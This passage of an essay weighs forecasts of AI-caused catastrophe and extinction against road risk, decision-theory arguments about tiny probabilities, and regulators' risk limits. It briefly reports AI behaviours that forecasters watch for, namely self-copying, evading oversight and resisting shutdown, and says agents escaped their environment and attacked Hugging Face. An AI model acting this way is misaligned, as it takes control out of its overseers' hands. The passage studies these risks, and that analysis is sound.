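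Some alarming percentages refer to disasters much smaller than human extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. But their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is "intolerable" under many risk frameworks, but the experts' answers can't show that the risk of extinction is that high. The institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. That is about twelve times the chance it gave, even assuming rapid progress, of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

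Individuals differ even more than groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance at 10% to 20% but says anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

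### Comparison with the road risk

To compare these figures with the American road risk of 0.12% per decade, we have to convert them to ten-year probabilities. If the risk is the same in every decade, a probability *p* over *T* years is equivalent to 1 − (1 − *p*)^(10/*T*) per decade.

| Source | Original estimate | Per decade | Multiple of the road risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.4 |
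| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | About 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 3 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | 0.5% | 4 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% by 2120 | 1% | 9 |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 0.3% | 0.2 to 2 |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 1.4% | 1 to 12 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% within a decade | More than 10% | More than 80 |

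The figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, is taken from *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first posted in 2025. The expert panel's entry is a range because its question covers any disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. An average person's risk would be a tenth of the figure in the third column if exactly a tenth died, and the whole figure if everyone died. Ord's estimate, like the one from Grace and colleagues, includes outcomes in which people survive.

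The superforecasters' estimate supports the view that cars are a greater danger than AI, while all the other extinction estimates support the opposite view. For the 2026 panel, the answer depends on how fast AI improves and how many people a disaster would kill. Work such as the new mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026, which Klainerman discusses, is already well beyond the slow scenario, though AI is much further from matching people at physical tasks.

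The conversion also leaves out when forecasters expect the danger. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, which made AI about a thousand times less dangerous than the roads for the rest of this decade. Most of their 0.38% risk falls after 2050. In the panel's rapid scenario, the risk is highest in the next few years, and the forecasts imply about a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity in the next ten years. The average person's risk of death over that period would then be at least 0.2%, which is higher than the road risk even if most people survived the catastrophe.

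### How wording and selection change the answers

In Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers, the median probability of extinction was 10% when the question specified loss of control of AI, but 5% when it covered AI advances of any kind. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be the more likely of the two. The questions were assigned at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine.

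Answers about dates were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. When participants gave probabilities for fixed years, their answers put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 34 years away. When they gave years for fixed probabilities, it was 17 years away.

Wording matters even more for people without special knowledge. When the tournament's organizers also surveyed the public, answers given as odds were about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. The version with odds also listed examples of rare events, such as an asteroid strike, so either the examples or the format could explain the difference. Many people who think extinction is "very unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage, and one in a million when they see other rare events beside the question. Specialists may do something similar, since four of the seven earlier estimates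 of AI risk listed in the tournament's background material were exactly 5%.

Survey questions that don't mention extinction can also give a different impression of researchers' views. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The center concluded that the existential threat isn't their main concern. A person can believe in a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, so this is consistent with a median of 5%, but it makes the 5% look less like a settled conviction.

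Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave a median answer of between 40% and 60%, before hearing the speakers, to a question adapted from the researchers' survey. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Skeptics may also decline to take part in surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was among about 20,000 people invited to the 2023 survey and declined because he thought the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Roughly one in seven of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but comparing response rates by career stage or region can't show whether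 worried people were more willing to answer.

Expertise in AI doesn't settle which answers to trust. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that the least worried tended to be the least familiar with them. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps only people who are already worried learn them. Peter McCluskey, a tournament participant quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, also raised doubts about the tournament's experts. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among those he met, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

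### The case that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor drew a stronger conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government that restricts what people may do must give reasons the public can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't such a reason. They object to using forecasts of AI catastrophe in public policy, though not to making them as research, and they consider three ways a forecaster might answer this objection.

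One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might raise or lower the estimate by 20%, which is still accurate enough to sell insurance. For AI, people have tried reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

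A forecaster could also calculate the answer from a tested theory. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers can estimate how often one does because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Physicists can then use nuclear test data to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies do about them.

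That leaves judgment, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record is almost no guide to how well someone forecasts rare events. In their mathematical example, two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the exact probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

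If *ε* is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give (0.01 here), the flaw affects only a share *ε* of the events, and it worsens the score only slightly on those. The average loss per event is about *ε*² on the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is about *ε*³ on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Luck changes the scores far more, so to be confident which forecaster is better, we would need about 1/*ε*⁴ events (100 million) with the logarithmic score and about 1/*ε*⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

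The calculation assumes that nearly all the questions are about ordinary events. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability was one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none would is only 5%, so 300 questions would be enough to expose the error. Telling one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 questions, however, and skill at judging rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI. The argument about track records is therefore weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but the lack of a reference class remains a serious problem.

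Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to start forecasting it. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimates too, but leave them aside because the people who want to restrict AI are the ones using high estimates.

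### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024) replies to these critics in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defending probabilities as one tool to use alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. Hickman discloses working for Metaculus. Stating probabilities also lets people check later who was right about AI's progress, which they can't do if an official only calls a risk "real but remote".

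A more basic reply is that a government can't avoid acting on some probability. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, $10 billion of spending on AI safety must lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points to break even. A finance minister who refuses the money because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the spending would lower the chance by less than that, either because the risk is close to zero or because the measures don't work. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the estimates being unreliable.

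Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter, recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can forecast such things, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

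Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for a ban on open models, which would restrict companies and researchers who have done no harm. It is a much weaker argument against funding research or testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support research on AI risks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about burdensome restrictions.

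A lower bound on the probability may be enough to decide on cheaper measures. A risk researcher quoted in the newsletter of Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, recommends first working out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision, and then asking only whether the probability is above that level. The estimates in the tables show how this works.

- The superforecasters' 0.05% per decade is among the lowest estimates from any group. Even at that level, $10 billion of safety work breaks even if it removes 3% of the risk.
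- A one-year pause is much harder to justify. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, the pause has to lower the chance of extinction by 0.076 percentage points. That is more than the superforecasters' entire risk for the decade, and about a fifth of the AI experts' 0.4%.
- The AI experts' figure is also close to the level below which Jones's model recommends no spending at all, so a small change in the estimate could reverse the model's advice.

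The lower bound is still a judgment, and some informed people reject it. The lowest quarter of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction close to zero. But rejecting the $10 billion because the danger is too small requires confidence that the risk is below about 1 in 65,000 per decade. If there is no reference class and no theory, that confidence is hard to justify. The lower bound is a good argument for research, testing and monitoring, but it can't justify a long pause or a ban, because that decision depends on whether the risk is 0.05% or 5%.

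Another reader of the essay pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that an estimate of AI risk usually includes the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Some participants in the tournament gave low figures partly because they expected effective regulation. A government that cited those figures as a reason not to regulate would remove one of the grounds for them. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, but AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. The 272 experts partly avoided this problem by answering twice. They put 18 of the 24 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe with no new measures, but only five with practical safeguards. The difference between two such answers is more useful for policy than either answer alone.

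### The tournament's record so far

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI's progress, especially the superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the AI experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

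Later forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. A quarter of the experts gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

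People who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers, since forecasters link the two. When the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. The 2026 panel's estimate for a disaster by 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Someone who had relied on the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate should therefore probably raise it, perhaps severalfold.

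The record doesn't support much more than that. An extinction forecast also depends on whether advanced AI would pursue harmful goals, whether people would notice in time, and whether it could kill people in remote places, and none of the resolved questions tested these judgments. Participants were wrong in the other direction about climate technology, overestimating how quickly green hydrogen would become cheap. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the institute found no link between people's accuracy and how high they put the long-run risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

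These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. In 2024 they wrote that anyone who used the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. On the questions resolved so far, the superforecasters had no overall advantage, and on AI they did worse.

### What would change a reasonable estimate

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the most useful question the participants found was whether independent testers would discover by 2030 that an AI system could copy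 itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates, or one percentage point.

Arithmetic helps explain why the gap would remain so wide. Suppose testers observe something that is five times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if not. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 4.8%, and someone who started at 0.1% should move to about 0.5%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of almost ten.

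Among the abilities to watch for, Scribner lists long-term planning without human help, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Later that year, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which showed that AI systems can leave their intended environment and do damage. That is a reason to raise an estimate somewhat, but the attack didn't show that the agents could survive for long against people trying to stop them. According to Axios, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Finding agents that do this against their developers' wishes would be much stronger evidence.

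Researchers can ask a narrower question about misuse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model had apparently done so by spring 2025. A randomized trial that found AI gave novices little help with real laboratory work would be a reason to lower the estimate again, at least for untrained attackers.

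Estimates of the risk of losing control of AI should fall if researchers learn to check a model's aims reliably, including when the model has a reason to hide them. They should also fall if developers run much more capable systems for years while skilled testers try and fail to get those systems to resist correction. The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. A decade without one is 99% likely if the true risk is 1% per decade and certain if the risk is zero, so it would hardly help anyone decide between the two.

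## Whether small probabilities of enormous loss should count in full

Even a very low estimate of AI risk can justify a lot of spending, because expected value multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. Some critics see this as a fault in the method. If a large enough loss can make up for even the smallest probability, anyone who describes a terrible enough disaster seems to have a claim on public money.

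### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009) turned this worry into a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, using an idea and a name from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because he finds the larger promise harder to believe. He thinks the man might return with 100 livres but probably doesn't have 20,000.

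The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life instead of money. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger would deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16), so the expected gain is 10^18 ÷ 10^16, or 100 days. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He wants as many happy days as possible and doesn't mind risk or delay, so he hands over the wallet.

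Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres suggest one reply to the mugger. If a promise becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows, a bigger promise has no more expected value than a small one. But it is hard to explain why this would be true of every promise, and the mugger makes his final offer only after Pascal names a probability. Another reply is that some other stranger might be just as likely to punish Pascal for paying, so the two possibilities cancel out. This works when there is no evidence either way, but it is weaker against people who worry about AI, because they can point to particular abilities and failures of actual systems.

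Pascal's mugging depends on a stake that can grow without limit. With 8.2 billion people alive and each life valued at $14.2 million, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 quadrillion is worth about $12. If we add the 10^16 future lives that Bostrom has used elsewhere, the same reduction saves one life in expectation and is worth $14.2 million. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) shows that with stakes of this kind, the mugger doesn't need to claim magic powers. In its dialogue, the mugger sits in a pub and asks for a pint, relying only on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that everyday actions affect it. If an argument for AI safety counts only people now alive, its stake can't grow in this way.

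### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such men ignore. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 but set the threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

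Pascal would keep his wallet under either rule, but their thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and many real decisions involve probabilities between the two. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. A change that small would count under Monton's rule but not under Buffon's.

Buffon's rule also gives different advice about the same danger depending on how we divide up the risk, and it is unclear which division to use. The average American's chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 3 million on any given day. Someone who applied the rule to each day separately would never wear a seat belt, although the risk for the whole year, 1 in 8,000, is above Buffon's threshold. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade is likewise only about 1 in 365,000 per day, and if the catastrophe could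 happen in 1,000 equally likely ways, each has a chance of 1 in 100,000. Both figures are below the threshold, although the 1% risk is above it.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a rule that ignores outcomes with probabilities below some threshold has the same problem with good outcomes. An even chance of ten more happy years is clearly worth having. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, so the rule could treat the whole offer as worthless.

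Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it leaves out the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of the probability. All the ways AI could kill everyone would fall together at the bad end, so a 1% risk would still count almost in full, however many ways there were. This solves the problem of dividing a risk by its causes, but we still have to decide whether to assess the risk for a day, a year or a decade.

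Any such line also makes people indifferent to large differences between the risks below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that someone who ignores improbable events will not care whether a small risk becomes much smaller or the possible harm much worse. A government using Buffon's line would pay nothing to cut the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in a billion, but it might pay a great deal to cut it from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 11,000, a far smaller improvement.

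### The price of each alternative

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the view that small probabilities should always count, which he calls fanaticism. It holds that for any modest good that is certain, and any probability above zero, there is some good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than having the certain one. Wilkinson illustrates this in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can give it to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or to speculative physics research, which has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. According to fanaticism, funding the research is better, even if the chance is 1 in 10^100.

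Wilkinson admits that counting tiny probabilities in full goes against his own intuition, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a chance of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons to distrust quick judgments, but they don't show that tiny probabilities should count in full, and the mistakes involved probabilities much larger than 1 in 10^100.

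His stronger argument is that the alternatives also have unacceptable results. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story in which someone about to die receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further ticket gives ten times as many years and is 0.1% less likely to work than the one before. Each exchange looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket that promises 10^50,000 years but has a chance of working below 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

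Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects implies one of three responses. A reckless person accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. A timid person refuses one of the exchanges, although it offers vastly more for a tiny increase in risk. Someone who finds every exchange good but the final result bad has to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

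Timidity looks like common sense, but it can conflict with a series of choices that almost everyone would make. Suppose a rescue device has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but with a 1% chance that it will partly fail when switched on and save only 999. Almost everyone would accept. A second change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the device saves an unimaginable number of people when it works and nobody when it fails. A timid theory can imply that the original device was at least as good as this one, even though every change seemed an obvious improvement.

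Timidity can also make a decision depend on unrelated facts. One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on total value, so that further good things add less and less. Helping hundreds of millions of poor people might then be nearly worthless if enough good had already happened in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar objection about events in ancient Egypt.

Recklessness is also hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite good, however small, is better than any certain finite good. Nobody has found a theory that avoids all these problems.

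Governments don't need to wait for an agreed theory of small probabilities before deciding on AI safety. Philosophers disagree most sharply about probabilities such as 1 in 10^21. Even a timid theory can give full weight to a 1 in 65,000 reduction in risk, provided that its limit on value is high enough or its threshold for ignoring probabilities is low enough. People who dismiss such reductions as negligible would also have to explain why they support roadside guardrails, each of which has only a small chance of ever saving anyone.

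One answer is that a country has many thousands of guardrails, so it can be confident that some of them will save lives. The philosopher Michael Zhao defends expected value in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* by arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to follow it consistently across a long series of decisions, even if they would avoid some of the gambles on their own. The argument is strongest when successes are frequent enough to average out. Out of 10,000 unrelated programs that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, about ten should succeed. If each chance is only 1 in 65,000, there is an 86% chance that none succeeds. A government that funds AI safety at the break-even point must therefore accept that the money will probably prevent nothing.

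### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

People who compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging often confuse the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that a particular action prevents it. A catastrophe can be fairly likely even if a particular action has only a tiny chance of preventing it.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe within ten years, on Ord's estimate | 1 in 100 |
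| A $10 billion safety program prevents a catastrophe, if it just breaks even | 1 in 65,000 |
| One person's $1,000 makes the difference, if ten million people fund the program equally | 1 in 650 billion |
| Pascal's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

A 1% chance of death within ten years is about eight times the risk of dying on American roads over the same period, and people wear seat belts to guard against that smaller risk. Someone who thinks AI is that dangerous can't reasonably dismiss the danger as a case of Pascal's mugging, in which the probability is too tiny to take seriously, but they can still doubt that a particular program would reduce it.

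If all ten million people ignored their own effect because it was so small, the program would get no money, even though it was worth its cost as a whole. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruists' website, compares work on such dangers to voting. One vote almost never decides an election, yet few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. The comparison is limited because we know that votes determine who wins, but not how much money for AI safety reduces the danger.

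### Regulators' limits on risk

In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks of death into three regions. A risk above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have it imposed on them, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits if those responsible have made it as low as reasonably practicable.

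The upper limits rarely matter in practice, because the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work. HSE also acts on some risks in the lowest region. Gas use killed an average of about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks. HSE's bottom limit marks where a regulator usually stops asking for more precautions, whereas Buffon treated any risk below his line as zero.

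The next table shows the earlier estimates of AI risk as yearly averages on HSE's scale for the public. The 2026 panel's ranges again depend on how many people a disaster would kill.

| Estimate | Yearly risk to an average person | Region on HSE's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022, for the years to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | Broadly acceptable |
| Superforecasters, 2022, for the years to 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable |
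| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 3,700 | Tolerable or unacceptable |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 700 | Unacceptable |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 1 in 100 | Unacceptable |

If AI were a chemical plant, most of these estimates would be high enough that its operator would have to make it safer or close it. Even the superforecasters' average to 2100 is 50 times the level at which HSE usually stops asking for improvements. American roads, at 1 in 8,000 a year, would also exceed HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public, but that limit is a poor fit for driving because drivers choose most of the risk themselves and benefit from the journey.

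The limits don't transfer easily from one site to a whole society, because a limit that seems strict for a few neighbors would allow many deaths across a nation. If 300 people live beside a plant and each faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, the plant kills one of them every 33 years on average. If all 68 million people in Britain faced that risk from one technology, it would kill 6,800 a year on average.

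HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. HSE developed this limit from studies of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable. HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, extends the limit to other sizes of accident by requiring one that is ten times as deadly to be ten times as rare. This formula would allow at most a 1 in 820 billion chance each year of an accident that killed all 8.2 billion people. Nobody could show that any powerful technology was that safe, and the risks from natural pandemics and asteroids already exceed that figure.

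HSE designed these criteria for major industrial installations and warns that they may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Society also loses little by closing one plant compared with giving up a technology that might prevent many deaths. HSE notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by providing heat and light and running hospital equipment.

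The rules for the middle region are more useful for AI than the numerical limits. They require operators to assess a risk with the best evidence available, reduce it as far as reasonable, and review it regularly. An operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggestion that, for risks near the upper limit, operators should pay up to ten times the value of the lives saved. At that ratio, cutting the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 650,000 would justify spending $10 billion on AI safety. A company that profits from a danger has a stronger duty to pay this much than taxpayers do, so the ratio suits rules for AI developers better than public budgets.

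### Where the value of a statistical life stops working

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a price for small changes in risk, and it gives impossible results when applied to large ones. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to about $4,700 trillion, or 150 years of the country's output. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) reports that most VSL estimates are 3 to 10 times average lifetime income or consumption, and warns that the VSL may not give consistent results when added up over a whole population.

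One of Jones's examples illustrates the limit on what people can pay. A person's yearly satisfaction is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today's, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Suppose the person faces a one-time probability *p* of dying now and can remove it by giving up a share *w* of consumption in every remaining year. They would accept any *w* up to the point where 7 − 1/(1 − *w*) equals (1 − *p*) × 6, so the most they would give up is *w* = 6*p* ÷ (1 + 6*p*). The VSL method, which multiplies the risk by the value of life, gives 6*p*.

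| Risk removed | Share of consumption by the VSL method | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is accurate enough for a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole program, and still fairly accurate for removing a 1% risk. It is badly inaccurate for someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that money could prevent it. That person should expect society to give up a great deal, but not three times what it has.

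### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes might be. If scientists knew exactly how widely the possible outcomes spread around the average, they could use a bell curve, in which the probability of an extreme outcome falls off very quickly. But they have to estimate the spread from limited evidence. Allowing for the chance that it is larger than estimated gives a distribution with "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes are much more likely.

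Fat tails matter because an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. Under a common assumption, cutting a person's consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable to them. The next table uses invented probabilities in which a disaster ten times as severe is only ten times as rare.

| Consumption left, compared with today | Probability | Value of an extra dollar, compared with today | Probability × value |
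|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each row is less likely than the one above it but adds ten times as much to the total. If the table continued forever, the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future would be infinite, and people today should give up almost anything to provide it, a result known as the dismal theorem. With thin tails, the probabilities would eventually fall faster than the values rose, and the worst rows would hardly matter.

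Weitzman avoided the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below a level at which people die. He derived that level from something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilization as a whole. If civilization is worth 100 years of consumption, the level is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 years, the level is 0.1%. Stopping the table at 1% gives a total of 11, while stopping at 0.1% gives 111. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the minimum level of consumption, which nobody knows.

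The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of probability distribution is important, but argued that the theorem holds only in the special case where the distribution has fat tails and the loss of satisfaction grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society should be willing to spend nearly everything to remove even a tiny chance that an asteroid destroys humanity. People don't behave that way, and few think they should. Nordhaus also pointed out that governments can learn and change course before a slow disaster such as climate change reaches its worst stage.

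Weitzman (2011) later replied that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. This is reasonable, because Nordhaus's objections rule out an infinite answer without showing how large the finite one should be. Being able to change course is less reassuring for AI than for the climate if a loss of control could be sudden or permanent.

The theorem gives little support to unlimited spending on AI safety. If we count only people now alive, the loss has a ceiling, however uncertain its probability. If we add future generations without limit, the ceiling disappears and the answer again depends on a number nobody knows. Strict rules also carry a small risk of very bad results, for example if a ban left a country defenseless against an AI-designed pathogen. If both action and inaction have fat tails, a government can't use the theorem to choose between them.

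### Paying to avert several catastrophes

A government that spends heavily on AI safety may face similar costs for preventing pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a government can't judge each of these costs separately when they are large.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date unless people prevent them. Consumption is 1 today. At the future date it will be 1 if people avert both, 1/2 if they avert one, and 1/4 if they avert neither. Satisfaction at each date is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so with no action the total is −1 − 4 = −5. To avert a catastrophe, people must give up the same share *w* of consumption at both dates.

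- Averting one catastrophe gives (−1 − 2) ÷ (1 − *w*). This equals −5 when *w* is 40%, so people would pay up to 40% to avert either one.
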